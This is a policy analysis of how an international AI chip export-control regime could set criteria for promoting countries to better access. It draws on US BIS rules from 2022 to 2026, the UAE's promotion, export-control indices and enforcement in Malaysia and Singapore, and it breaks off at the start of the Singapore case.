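# Designing Promotion Criteria for States in an International AI Compute Access Regime

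## How countries came to have different access to AI chips

An AI compute access regime is a set of government rules on who may buy the chips used to train and run advanced AI, and how many. Countries are sorted into access tiers, groups that receive chips on the same terms. Promotion is a country's move to better terms, through either a change of tier or a higher limit within its tier, and promotion criteria are the conditions it must meet first. The only large working examples of such regimes are American. The United States has redrawn its groups several times since 2022 and has said very little about how a country could move up.

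### Why chips are the point of control

Compute is the processing power of AI chips. Training a model takes a lot of it at once, because developers run huge quantities of data through the model while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, set up the tiers of January 2025 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). According to that rule, training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips over several months. BIS reasoned that nobody can train such a model without a large cluster of chips, and that the number of operations in a training run is a reasonable proxy for the model's capability, though it acknowledged that better measures might emerge.

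Chips are also easier to control than the models they are used to train. A thief can instantly send copies of stolen model weights anywhere in the world, but chips have to be physically shipped, and the data centers that house them have fixed locations. Some buyers still get around chip controls. BIS pointed to credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries that the controls did not cover. The general term for this problem is diversion, which means moving controlled chips to a buyer, place or use that the license or rule forbids.

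Few firms can supply AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), a think-tank commentary, judged that US firms were by far the dominant exporters of AI hardware in January 2025. It added that the leverage this gives the United States may erode as China learns to make advanced chips at scale. US jurisdiction also covers chips that foreign plants make with certain US technology or software, so a chip made in Taiwan can need a US license.

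An export license is a government's permission to sell particular goods to a particular buyer for a particular use. Three things decide how hard it is for a country to get chips. The first is whether sellers need a license for that destination. The second is whether a license exception applies, which lets a seller ship without applying if the deal meets set conditions. The third is the officials' review policy, which matters most when a license is required and no exception applies. An application reviewed under a "presumption of approval" is much more likely to succeed than one reviewed under a "presumption of denial". A government can also approve a company in advance as a validated end user, so that shipments to it no longer need individual licenses.

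BIS compares shipments of different chips using total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls begin at 4,800 TPP per chip, and lower for chips with high performance for their area. Adding up the TPP of every chip gives the size of an order, a data center or a country's stock, and dividing the total by 15,800 gives the equivalent number of H100s.

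### From controls on China to tiers for the world

The first controls on advanced AI chips date from 7 October 2022, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They required a license for sales to China and to certain blacklisted organizations. In October 2023 BIS extended them to three country groups in the US export regulations. One group, D:5, covers the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The other two cover further destinations that BIS considered a concern, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. BIS also began to require a license for sales anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau, which extended the controls to foreign subsidiaries.

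The Gulf states had to bargain for access to chips. According to Carnegie, the Emirati technology company G42 got its Nvidia chips after months of negotiation, during which it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took on Microsoft as a partner. American officials considered the deal a success, but they also concluded that they could not keep negotiating separate deals with each country. They wanted a standard approval system to replace at least some of these negotiations.

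The result was the January 2025 rule. Earlier controls rested on the view that even a few advanced chips could help the armed forces and intelligence services of hostile states. With the new rule, BIS turned to large quantities going to all other countries. It required a license for every destination in the world, then relaxed that requirement to different degrees for different groups.

The top group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a license or a limit on quantity. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. Local branches of companies based elsewhere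 did not qualify. The bottom group, made up of the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, stayed under the strict rules it already faced.

Every other country fell in the middle, under quantity limits. The White House published rough conversions into chips when the rule came out.

| Limit in the middle group | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per calendar year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
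| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country whose government has given assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |

A university that wanted 1,000 H100s (15.8 million TPP) could receive them without a license, provided its supplier had a certificate that the university was under its yearly limit. A data-center company that wanted 10,000 needed a license, and the order would have used a fifth of its country's allocation. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its allocation of 790 million TPP and would refuse applications after that. Validated companies had their own allocations, which BIS set about a generation behind the frontier and, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, counted separately from the country's.

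BIS put its controls on model weights at 10^26 training operations, the level at which it expected the next and more dangerous generation of models. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that speed, a country's full allocation of 50,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about two months, while the 1,700 allowed under the small-order exception would need nearly five years. The exception was therefore safe enough for any one buyer. It was looser for a country as a whole because, by the White House's account, small orders did not count against the national limit. Thirty buyers who each used their full yearly exception would have brought in as many chips as the entire country allocation.

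The 790 million figure was also ambiguous, which would have mattered to a government planning a national data-center program. BIS described it as a ceiling on all the chips installed in a country up to the end of 2027, but elsewhere in the same notice said that it would measure progress by the chips it licensed "in a given calendar year".

### What the top list asked of a country

BIS said the 18 partners met two criteria: their governments had "implemented measures to prevent diversion of advanced technologies", and their ecosystems would "enable and encourage firms to use advanced AI models" to advance the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

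Both criteria are sensible, but neither is usable as written. The first does not distinguish a country with a good export-control statute from one whose customs officers actually stop shipments. Six pages later, BIS restated the second as an ecosystem for uses that "may have significant economic benefits" and dropped the shared interests. A neutral country with a large and honest cloud industry might well pass the later version but fail the earlier one.

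In its explanation of the rule, BIS described the two tests and then listed the countries. It gave no scores and did not say what evidence it had considered for any country, or which test an excluded country had failed and by how much. It also described no procedure by which a government could apply to join. These omissions mattered because the list left out countries that might reasonably have expected a place. Carnegie noted that India and almost two dozen NATO members were in the middle group. Checking the list against NATO's 32 members gives 19, including Poland and Portugal.

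Carnegie describes the top group as the Five Eyes intelligence partners, close NATO allies, and partners with key roles in the AI supply chain, such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. This description fits the group's membership well and explains it better than the official tests do. But if those were the real criteria, good conduct could not have moved any country up, because a country cannot acquire a chip industry or a wartime intelligence partnership by tightening its customs checks.

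The nearest thing to a promotion was an increase of up to 100 percent in a country's allocation, though the country would have stayed in the middle group. The increase depended on government assurances, which were commitments by the recipient government to protect the chips in line with US security interests. Once Washington was satisfied, BIS would add the country to a second list and raise its limit. There was the beginning of a procedure, in which the State and Commerce Departments could open talks themselves, or a company applying for a license could say that it wanted a higher limit and name an official in the foreign government for BIS to contact. It was much less clear what the government had to promise. BIS spoke of "appropriate national security assurances", while the White House said that the arrangements would align a country's policies on export control, technology security and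 clean energy with those of the United States.

Companies got much more guidance than governments did. A data-center owner seeking validated status had a list of information to submit and security guidelines to follow. Several US agencies would review its application, and BIS would publish its name if it succeeded. BIS evidently knew how to write an admission procedure, but it wrote one only for companies and left governments to rely on diplomacy.

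Discretion appeals to the government that holds the chips because it can reward an ally quickly and never has to admit a country that meets the letter of a standard while its officials ignore violations. The drawback is how the countries left waiting respond. Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, and the industry's more serious argument, as Carnegie reports it, was that limits and paperwork would push the middle group towards Chinese suppliers. The Biden administration replied that it saw no evidence that China could export AI chips in large numbers, then or in the near future. That was a fair assessment in January 2025, but it will become outdated, and as the alternatives improve, governments will increasingly want to know what they get for cooperating with Washington.

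### Non-enforcement, the interval and repeal

The tiers were never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

The replacement did not come that year. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows regulatory notices. A year after the announcement, the January 2025 rule was still formally law. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind it, and that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself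 a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

The January 2025 rule had moved the older chip controls to a different part of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the 2023 license requirement still applied. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 said licenses were still required for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. In practice, the restrictions were again roughly those of 2023, with licenses required for countries of concern and for companies based in embargoed countries, and no quantity limits for the rest.

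BIS continued to change countries' access in 2026. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In July, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) took the UAE off two lists of concern, one for missile technology and one for chemical and biological weapons, and promoted it to group A:5, whose members can use some of the broadest license exceptions. UAE government agencies and approved companies may now receive advanced AI chips without a license. Other buyers in the UAE still need one, so the promotion is much narrower than the change of group suggests.

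The reasons BIS gave can be read as implied criteria. Some would belong in any list: the UAE runs a trade control system for sensitive goods, hosts an American export control officer, and works with BIS to keep smuggling networks from exploiting its ports. Others were the UAE's support for a recent US military operation, its position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. BIS did not say in its Federal Register notice how much weight each reason carried. Another government could copy the trade controls but could hardly match the investment, and it has no way to tell whether the controls alone would have been enough.

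BIS formally repealed the January 2025 rule on 19 November 2026, when it published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule removes the worldwide license requirement, and with it the reason for the country allocations and the top list. BIS states that the January 2025 rule "has never been enforced", so the tiers show how officials thought about the problem but not whether the limits or the assurances would have held. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS kept from the old rule an exception for chip manufacturing and its worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made chips.

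A patchwork of license requirements replaced the tiers. Sellers need licenses to supply the older groups of concern, five more countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, and data centers that rent substantial computing power to companies from embargoed countries. BIS also warns that it may downgrade countries that tolerate evasion. Governments can therefore learn one way to lose access from the rule, but the only recent example of a country gaining access depended on a mixture of export controls, military help and money.

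## Deciding what is judged and what promotion brings

BIS never said which problem each of its reasons for promoting the UAE was supposed to solve. A designer who wants other governments to be able to follow should start with the problems the regime is trying to prevent, because they determine whom to judge and what to offer them.

### Which harms a test can reach

In its January 2025 rule, BIS named most of the harms. It feared theft and diversion, and it feared that buyers would use advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks or conduct mass surveillance. It also wanted the United States to keep its technological lead, which it treated as a security interest in its own right.

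Remote access means using chips over a network without taking possession of them. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside the export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Until November 2026, therefore, a foreign data center could rent a Chinese company the same chips that nobody could ship to that company without a license.

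These harms require different kinds of evidence. In the table, know-your-customer (KYC) checks are a cloud provider's efforts to identify its customers and their owners.

| Harm | Test that bears on it | What a country could pass and still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Export-control enforcement; record of past diversion | Smuggling that nobody detected |
| Remote use by barred customers | Cloud providers' KYC checks | A well-disguised front company |
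| Theft of model weights | Data-center security | Weakness against the most capable state hackers |
| Harmful use by the recipient | Declared uses, official visits, government assurances | The plans of its own government, or the next one |
| Loss of the exporter's lead | None | Not applicable |

The last row has no test because good conduct does not reduce that risk. A country that stops every smuggler, vets every cloud customer and guards its data centers perfectly can still use its chips to build an AI industry that overtakes the exporter's. It is better placed to do so than a badly run country because it will get more chips. An exporter that cares about this needs a capability ceiling, which limits a country's compute regardless of its conduct. BIS included such ceilings in the January 2025 rule. An American company with the broadest form of approval had to keep at least half of its AI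 computing power in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the top group of countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group, however well that country policed its ports.

Tests can only partly assess the risk of harmful use. If a private customer misuses chips, a competent government can investigate, and its record of doing so gives the exporter some evidence about that risk. If the government itself is the user, it would be the one breaking the assurances it gave. An end-use check is an official visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer declared and are used as declared. It can reveal that a server is missing, but it will rarely reveal the purpose of a model running on the server. Governments also change faster than data centers do, so a new government inherits chips that its predecessor qualified for.

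Protection against theft needs its own test, because a good customs service does not stop hackers. BIS accepted in 2025 that some risk of theft or diversion remains even when the buyer is a validated company in an allied country with robust export controls.

### Whose conduct counts

American officials have tried almost every available unit: countries, companies, data centers, purchases and single shipments.

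Companies are natural candidates for judging, since they have records to inspect and business to lose. In October 2024, BIS extended validated end user status to data centers that met strict requirements up front, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports. Three months later, BIS split the status in two. A "universal" validated end user, headquartered in a top-group country, could build data centers almost anywhere if it gave 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. A "national" validated end user could come from any country outside the embargoed group, but had a separate allocation for each country where it operated. If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed the status.

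BIS can revoke validated end-user status. In September 2025, it published *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, which ended the status of companies in China, including Intel's subsidiary in Dalian, effective 31 December.

When companies are judged one at a time, no one checks the country's total. By 2027 a national validated end user could have held 5.06 billion TPP in a single country, or about 320,000 H100s, more than six times the allocation for all the country's unvalidated buyers together. BIS allowed several such companies per country, so three could have brought in almost a million H100s.

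A data center is easier to inspect than a company because it doesn't move. BIS used it as the unit in the November 2026 rule, which requires a license for renting to companies from embargoed countries or Macau above 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s. A training run of 10^26 operations would take roughly ten years at that size, so the threshold is strict for any one site. Customers could try to avoid it by using several sites, but Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up "linked" data centers, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A customer who rents a little from each of several unconnected sites would apparently stay under the threshold. Such a customer would have difficulty training a large model but could easily run many copies of a smaller one.

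Early in 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have graded chip purchases by size, regardless of the buyer's location. It never published the draft, but details leaked to the press, and Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describe the same three bands. Orders of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had an easier approval process. Buyers placing larger orders would have needed clearance from Commerce before anyone applied for a license, and would have had to disclose their business activities and accept possible inspections. For clusters of around 200,000 chips under one operator in one country, the rule would have required security assurances from the host government and investment in American AI from the buyer's side.

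There is a decent argument for judging by size, since frontier models are trained on large clusters and officials can count chips more reliably than they can judge intentions. But size doesn't measure a country's conduct, and under the draft a country with excellent enforcement would have gained nothing by it on a medium-sized order. The draft also covered close allies, so Nscale, a British company planning to supply Microsoft with 200,000 GB300s, would have faced American scrutiny at its European sites. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, agreed that the draft could help prevent diffusion but worried that the administration wanted worldwide licensing as leverage over allies. A White House official disowned the text, and Commerce withdrew it on 13 March.

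For China, BIS judges individual shipments. Under its January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), an exporter that makes nine certifications can get case-by-case review for chips, including Nvidia's H200, that fall below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Four certifications concern the chips and the American market, and BIS can check them within the United States. They cover sales figures and specifications, proof that US customers will not have to wait, a cap on the Chinese share, and tests of samples from every shipment by an independent American laboratory. The other five depend largely on what the Chinese customer tells the exporter. They cover military use, the customer's KYC procedures, its remote users in China and seven other places, its cloud services and its physical security. A cloud provider must also not pass model weights trained on the chips to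 undisclosed users without permission.

BIS therefore gets better evidence about what the chip is than about what happens to it afterwards. According to Fudan University, Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy similarly argued that BIS would struggle to verify where the chips went and how customers used them once they reached a competitor.

The cap on exports to China is odd because it depends on US sales rather than on how far anyone trusts the recipient. China and Macau together may receive up to half the computing power that US customers have bought in the same chip model since it went on sale. If a chipmaker had sold 400,000 H200s in the US, it could apply to send 200,000 to China. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, so that would be four times what the January 2025 rule allotted to an ordinary middle-group country for three years. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises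 Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS still presumes denial for a Chinese-owned customer in Singapore, so the same firm, oddly, has a better chance of getting the chips in China.

Judging only these smaller units leaves out what only a state can do. A company cannot open a suspicious container at the port, compel a shell company to name its owners, jail a smuggler or let foreign inspectors into the country. It also cannot refuse its own government for long if that government wants its chips or its customers' data. A company that complies fully may share a free-trade zone with resellers that do not comply at all, and testing that company would not reveal them. These are reasons to judge countries, and they are strongest for diversion, because stopping it depends on customs offices and courts.

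Judging a whole country burdens honest firms for their neighbors' conduct. In November 2026, BIS singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as diversion risks. It exempted buyers in those countries from the license requirement if their headquarters or ultimate parent was in the United States, subject to reporting. A careful Malaysian-owned data center therefore faces a license requirement that an American-owned one nearby avoids. This unfairness does give Malaysian companies a reason to press their government for better enforcement.

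A designer can judge both countries and companies. BIS did this for the UAE, pairing the new country group with a list of approved recipients. The list names eight American technology companies and two Emirati ones, G42 and Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The approval of government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors. For AI chips, it seems right to use the country test to decide whether the state can police the trade and the company test to decide who may take part in it.

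### What promotion is worth

In its Federal Register notice, BIS estimated that promoting the UAE would spare exporters about 50 license applications a year, saving 25 hours of paperwork and $950. Savings that small won't persuade a government to reform its customs service. Governments want more chips, or at least confidence that the chips will arrive, so the designer has to decide which of these to offer and what to require in return.

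A higher limit, such as the larger allocation offered in January 2025, adds compute more directly than any other reward, so it is the most attractive to the candidate and the most damaging to grant by mistake.

Exemption from licenses can have the same effect if it comes without a limit. The exporting government also loses the chance to refuse a bad deal, and may not learn of the deal at all. In 2025, BIS defended its worldwide license requirement partly by arguing that it would show officials where the chips were, who had them and what they were used for. A presumption of approval gives the buyer most of the confidence that an exemption would, while officials still see every application and can refuse one.

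Faster decisions require only staff time from the exporting government. When a company in the UAE asks to join the approved list, the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide and BIS has five more to tell the applicant. A developer with a half-built data center may care more about a firm decision date than about the form the approval takes. An exporting government could offer deadlines to countries that are still building a record.

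Lighter reporting should come at the end of the promotion process. In its January 2025 rule, BIS set reporting thresholds according to trust. Exporters using the small-order exception had to report shipments above 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), while reporting for top-group buyers began at 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s). The higher threshold saves trusted buyers some trouble, but the exporting government would also need reports to find out that it had trusted the wrong country. The November 2026 exemption for American companies in the five risky countries is a better approach because it removes the license requirement but still requires reporting.

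Rewards should also fit what the test has shown. Passing a test of customs enforcement is good evidence that chips sold to a country stay there, which supports a presumption of approval or an exemption for ordinary orders. It is much weaker support for doubling the country's allocation, because the extra risk comes largely from what the country itself might do with the chips. Some governments probably won't make expensive reforms just for quicker paperwork, so the regime will also have to offer some increase in quantity, under a ceiling.

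### Five requirements for a criterion

A criterion that a government can use, and that an exporter can rely on, has to meet five requirements.

1. An outsider can observe it. Otherwise the exporter is taking the candidate's word.
2. It is within the government's power. A country cannot move further from China by decree.
3. It is costly to fake. Doing the thing should be cheaper than staging a convincing imitation.
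4. It bears on a named harm, so that meeting it makes the country a safer place to send chips.
5. It is attainable. There is a point at which the country has done enough, and a well-run government of modest means could reach it.

The requirements conflict, because what outsiders can see most easily, such as a statute or a signing ceremony, is usually also the easiest to stage.

Investment in the exporter's economy was one of the UAE's credentials, and the withdrawn draft made it a condition for the largest purchases. Money already spent is visible and hard to fake. A pledge is neither, and the UAE's promise of about $1.4 trillion runs over a decade. Most countries would find this criterion unattainable. Tom's Hardware reports that recent licenses for the UAE required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home, which roughly doubles the price of building.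 Investment meets the fourth requirement better than its critics allow, because the exporter is less likely to lose its lead if American capacity grows with the recipient's. But it does nothing about diversion, theft or misuse, and a rich country that fails to stop smuggling through its ports could still buy a promotion.

"Shared values" fails nearly every test of a good promotion criterion. Two officials looking at the same country can disagree about its values, and no event would settle the matter. Any government can declare that it shares them. A government can change its policies but can't quickly change what its people believe, and nobody can say how much sharing is enough. Still, the phrase reflects a real worry that the recipient will use its chips for repression or side with the exporter's enemies in a crisis. The risk of repression can be turned into testable criteria, such as whether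 courts have to approve surveillance and whether they ever refuse. Loyalty in a crisis can't be tested this way, and an exporter that cares about it should say openly that it is making a political choice and reflect that choice in the ceiling.

The criterion "has passed an export-control law" looks much better. Anyone can read the law, any government with a working legislature can pass one, and it is relevant to diversion. It is weak on the third requirement, because a ministry can copy a model statute in a few months, appoint no inspectors and prosecute nobody. Once promotion depends on having the statute, some governments will do this. The law is worth requiring as a first step, because customs officers need legal authority to stop a shipment. But promotion should depend on enforcement, as shown by how many shipments the state has stopped, which firms it has fined and whether anyone has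 gone to prison.

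## Testing a country's export-control enforcement

Enforcement involves several jobs done by different people. Legislators make it an offense to pass chips on without permission, and licensing officers decide who gets permission. Customs officers have to recognize a rack of AI servers when it passes through the port, and police and prosecutors have to act when somebody lies about a shipment. A country can do one of these jobs well and another badly, so a general verdict such as "strong export controls" is little help to an exporter. The table lists evidence for each job and separates written law from the capacity to apply it and from results.

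| Step | Kind of evidence | What the government could submit | How an outsider could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on re-export, transit and brokering of AI chips | Paper | Statute, control list, directives in force | Read them, then ask the ministry about invented cases |
| Licensing office | Capacity | Staff numbers; applications received, refused and pending | Read a sample of files; interview exporters |
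| Customs data | Capacity | Import and export records by chip model | Compare them with the exporting country's shipment records |
| Investigations | Results | Cases opened, where each lead came from, how each ended | Trace the leads that the exporting government passed on |
| Penalties | Results | Charges, convictions, fines, seized assets | Search court records |
| Foreign end-use checks | Paper, then results | A standing agreement and a log of requests | Consult the exporting government's own log |

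### Checking each step

The law has to cover every route out of the country, including re-export (sending imported goods on to a third country) and transit and transshipment (moving goods that only pass through). It also has to cover brokering, where a trader arranges a sale between two other countries. Asking officials about an invented case reveals more than reading the statute. Suppose a local trader buys 100 AI servers, keeps them in a free-trade zone for a week and flies them to Shenzhen. Officials who use their law regularly can name the permit the trader needed and the penalty for not having it.

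The licensing office's record of refusals is worth checking closely. If the office has approved every application for three years, the applicants may all be honest, or the office may be approving applications without checking them. Assessors should be able to tell which by looking in the files for evidence that anyone asked who the final user was.

Customs data is probably the hardest step. A declaration for 917 servers could cover ordinary web-hosting machines or, at eight AI chips per server, more than 7,300 AI chips, so the records need to include the chip model and preferably serial numbers. An outsider can then compare export records with import records. If exporting countries recorded 20,000 chips leaving for a country whose customs service recorded only 12,000 arriving, someone has to explain the difference of 8,000.

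Sales figures can't substitute for testing enforcement, because a company can pay in one country and take delivery in another. Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that products Nvidia sold to Singapore and delivered there made up less than 1 percent of its revenue. The rest of Nvidia's billing to Singapore entities involved no shipment into the country, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

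An exporting government can test a candidate country's enforcement by tracking what happens to the leads it passes on. If it sent ten credible tips, it can ask how many the police pursued, how long they took and how each case ended. Because the exporter knows about all ten, the candidate cannot report only its successes. The number of prosecutions is a weaker measure, since a country with no cases may have no smuggling or may not be looking for it. If a small country never receives a lead, the two governments could agree to send a few misdeclared test consignments through the port and see whether customs officers stop them.

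### What the Peddling Peril Index measures

Only one public project comprehensively scores export controls worldwide. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that works mainly on nuclear proliferation, ranks 200 countries and territories in its Peddling Peril Index. The fourth edition, *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024), appeared in June 2024 and uses information from 2022 and 2023. It awards up to 1,300 points on 104 indicators in five components. The fourth component covers proliferation financing, which means paying for illicit weapons-related purchases.

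| Country | Rank | International commitment (max. 100) | Legislation (200) | Monitoring and detection (200) | Preventing proliferation financing (400) | Enforcement (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 89 | 198 | 157 | 269 | 360 |
| Singapore | 5 | 70 | 192 | 166 | 265 | 348 |
| UAE | 36 | 59 | 200 | 166 | 163 | 312 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 43 | 198 | 145 | 190 | 305 |
| Brazil | 50 | 67 | 188 | 159 | 102 | 276 |
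| Thailand | 55 | 59 | 180 | 153 | 152 | 233 |
| Taiwan | 62 | 33 | 199 | 104 | 223 | 174 |
| Indonesia | 90 | 57 | 93 | 135 | 149 | 166 |
| China | 94 | 57 | 197 | 162 | 105 | 58 |

China's scores are the best argument against promoting countries for their statutes. China has 197 of 200 points for legislation, more than Singapore, but only 58 of 400 for enforcement. Every country in the table except Indonesia scores between 180 and 200 for legislation, so those scores hardly distinguish them. Worldwide, countries earn 63 percent of the available points for legislation and 42 percent for enforcement.

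Even the enforcement component mixes indicators of capacity with indicators that come closer to results. Its 28 indicators include the legal power to stop goods in transit, legal-assistance treaties, participation in foreign training, a corruption ranking and a rating of how well the police investigate crime in general. These mostly describe capacity. Countries also earn points for belonging to Interpol, which 193 of the 200 do. The indicators closer to results include a deduction for involvement in violations of sanctions on North Korea.

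Some of this carries over to AI chips. Honest customs officers and working courts help against any kind of smuggling. A public register of who really owns each company, which earns points under financing, is useful too, since chip smugglers also hide behind front companies. The Institute compares trade records as well, using published estimates of the gap between what one country reports sending and what its partner reports receiving. An exporter could do the same for chips.

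Other parts apply poorly to AI chips. Albright and colleagues say that their indicators primarily concern nuclear and nuclear-related trade. Customs officers trained to spot a suspicious vacuum valve may be unable to tell which of two identical-looking servers holds controlled chips. AI chips also have many lawful buyers in the countries they pass through, so finding a crate of them is not in itself evidence of a violation.

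BIS's decisions about chips give a rough test of the index. The five countries it singled out as diversion risks in November 2026 rank 5th, 40th, 50th, 55th and 90th, so they are not clustered at the bottom. Singapore ranks above Germany. This doesn't prove the scores wrong, because a good customs service at a very busy port can let more chips through than a bad one at a quiet port. The Institute partly allows for this by grouping countries of transshipment concern separately, including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. But the score itself measures the quality of a country's controls, and an exporter also needs to know how much smuggling those controls face.

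The index fits the top list of January 2025 better. Seventeen of the 18 partners rank in the top 28, and the exception is Taiwan, which the Institute marks as difficult to rank because of its status. But Singapore, Latvia, the Czech Republic and Portugal all rank in the top ten, and BIS left them in the middle group even though preventing diversion was one of the agency's two stated criteria.

Albright and colleagues worked from open sources, sent no one to inspect countries and relied partly on what governments report about themselves, though they checked reported laws against the published texts where they could. They also say that scoring above their cutoffs for high scorers does not mean that a country's controls are adequate. An exporter should therefore not use the index as a pass mark, but it would work better as a first screen. The Institute shares a full breakdown with any government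 that asks, so a candidate could submit its breakdown and inspectors could start with the weakest component.

The Commerce Department once drafted a much shorter test. In February 2007 it proposed a category for "destinations of diversion concern". As Albright and colleagues summarize the draft, with slight changes, officials would have weighed five things:

- the volume of goods passing through
- the adequacy of export and re-export controls
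- the country's ability and willingness to stop diversion
- the government's own part in diversion
- its cooperation with the exporting government

That list suits chips better than the index does, since it includes volume and cooperation. Albright and colleagues report that Commerce never had to finalize it because the countries it was aimed at created control systems first. The threat of worse access evidently led these countries to pass laws, but that doesn't show whether they enforced them.

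### Malaysia: a permit rule without import records

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 covers export, transshipment, transit and brokering, according to Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a law firm's note. On 14 July 2025 the trade ministry extended the Act to AI chips with immediate effect. All exports, transshipment and transit of high-performance US-origin chips would need a permit, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). Anyone who knew or reasonably suspected that goods would be misused also had to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead.

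The legal basis is weaker than the announcement suggests. The ministry acted under section 12 of the Act, a "catch-all" power over goods not on its control list. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the power applies where there is knowledge or reasonable belief that the goods may be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. A trader who sold servers to a Chinese cloud company could argue, perhaps correctly, that he had no reason to suspect a weapons program. Listing the chips by name or performance would remove most of that argument. The Sun reported in July 2025 that the ministry was still reviewing whether to do so. Albright and colleagues observe that many countries have a catch-all clause but little experience of using it. A promotion test should therefore give more credit for listing chips than for having a catch-all clause.

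The larger gap is in customs data. On 1 December 2026, more than 16 months after the permit rule took effect, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani asked parliament how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce its controls "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". Regulators and customs officials lacked complete records of Nvidia's local data-center customers, so the minister asked the United States for the names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). An export permit rule helps the authorities only when exporters apply. To notice chips that have left without a permit, officials need a record of what was imported.

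Johari's request was reasonable, because American sellers know who their customers are, while Malaysian customs officers may see only a box of servers. It was also an admission that Malaysia would fail the customs step today. A regime could turn the request into a test in which the exporting government hands over the importer list for one quarter's shipments and Malaysia has 60 days to locate each consignment. The test would cost little, and Malaysia has the power to carry it out. The exporting government could check the reported locations by visiting a random sample of the sites.

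Malaysia acted quickly once the pressure rose. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 the ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips and, if so, whether lawfully. By 1 December the government had ordered operators across 117 approved data-center projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with seven firms that Washington had blacklisted over the suspected diversion of Nvidia hardware. It had good reason to hurry, because banking executives said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers had stalled, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

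Malaysia's checks and orders are some evidence of enforcement, but they are not penalties. To pass a test based on results, Malaysia would have to show what the customs review found and what happened to anyone who broke the permit rule.

### Singapore: prosecutions without an export-control charge

There is more evidence of enforcement in Singapore, where police began investigating after an anonymous tip-off. The home affairs minister said the tip-off did not come from any country. Preliminary investigations found that Dell and Super Micro servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, had gone to companies in Singapore and then on to Malaysia.

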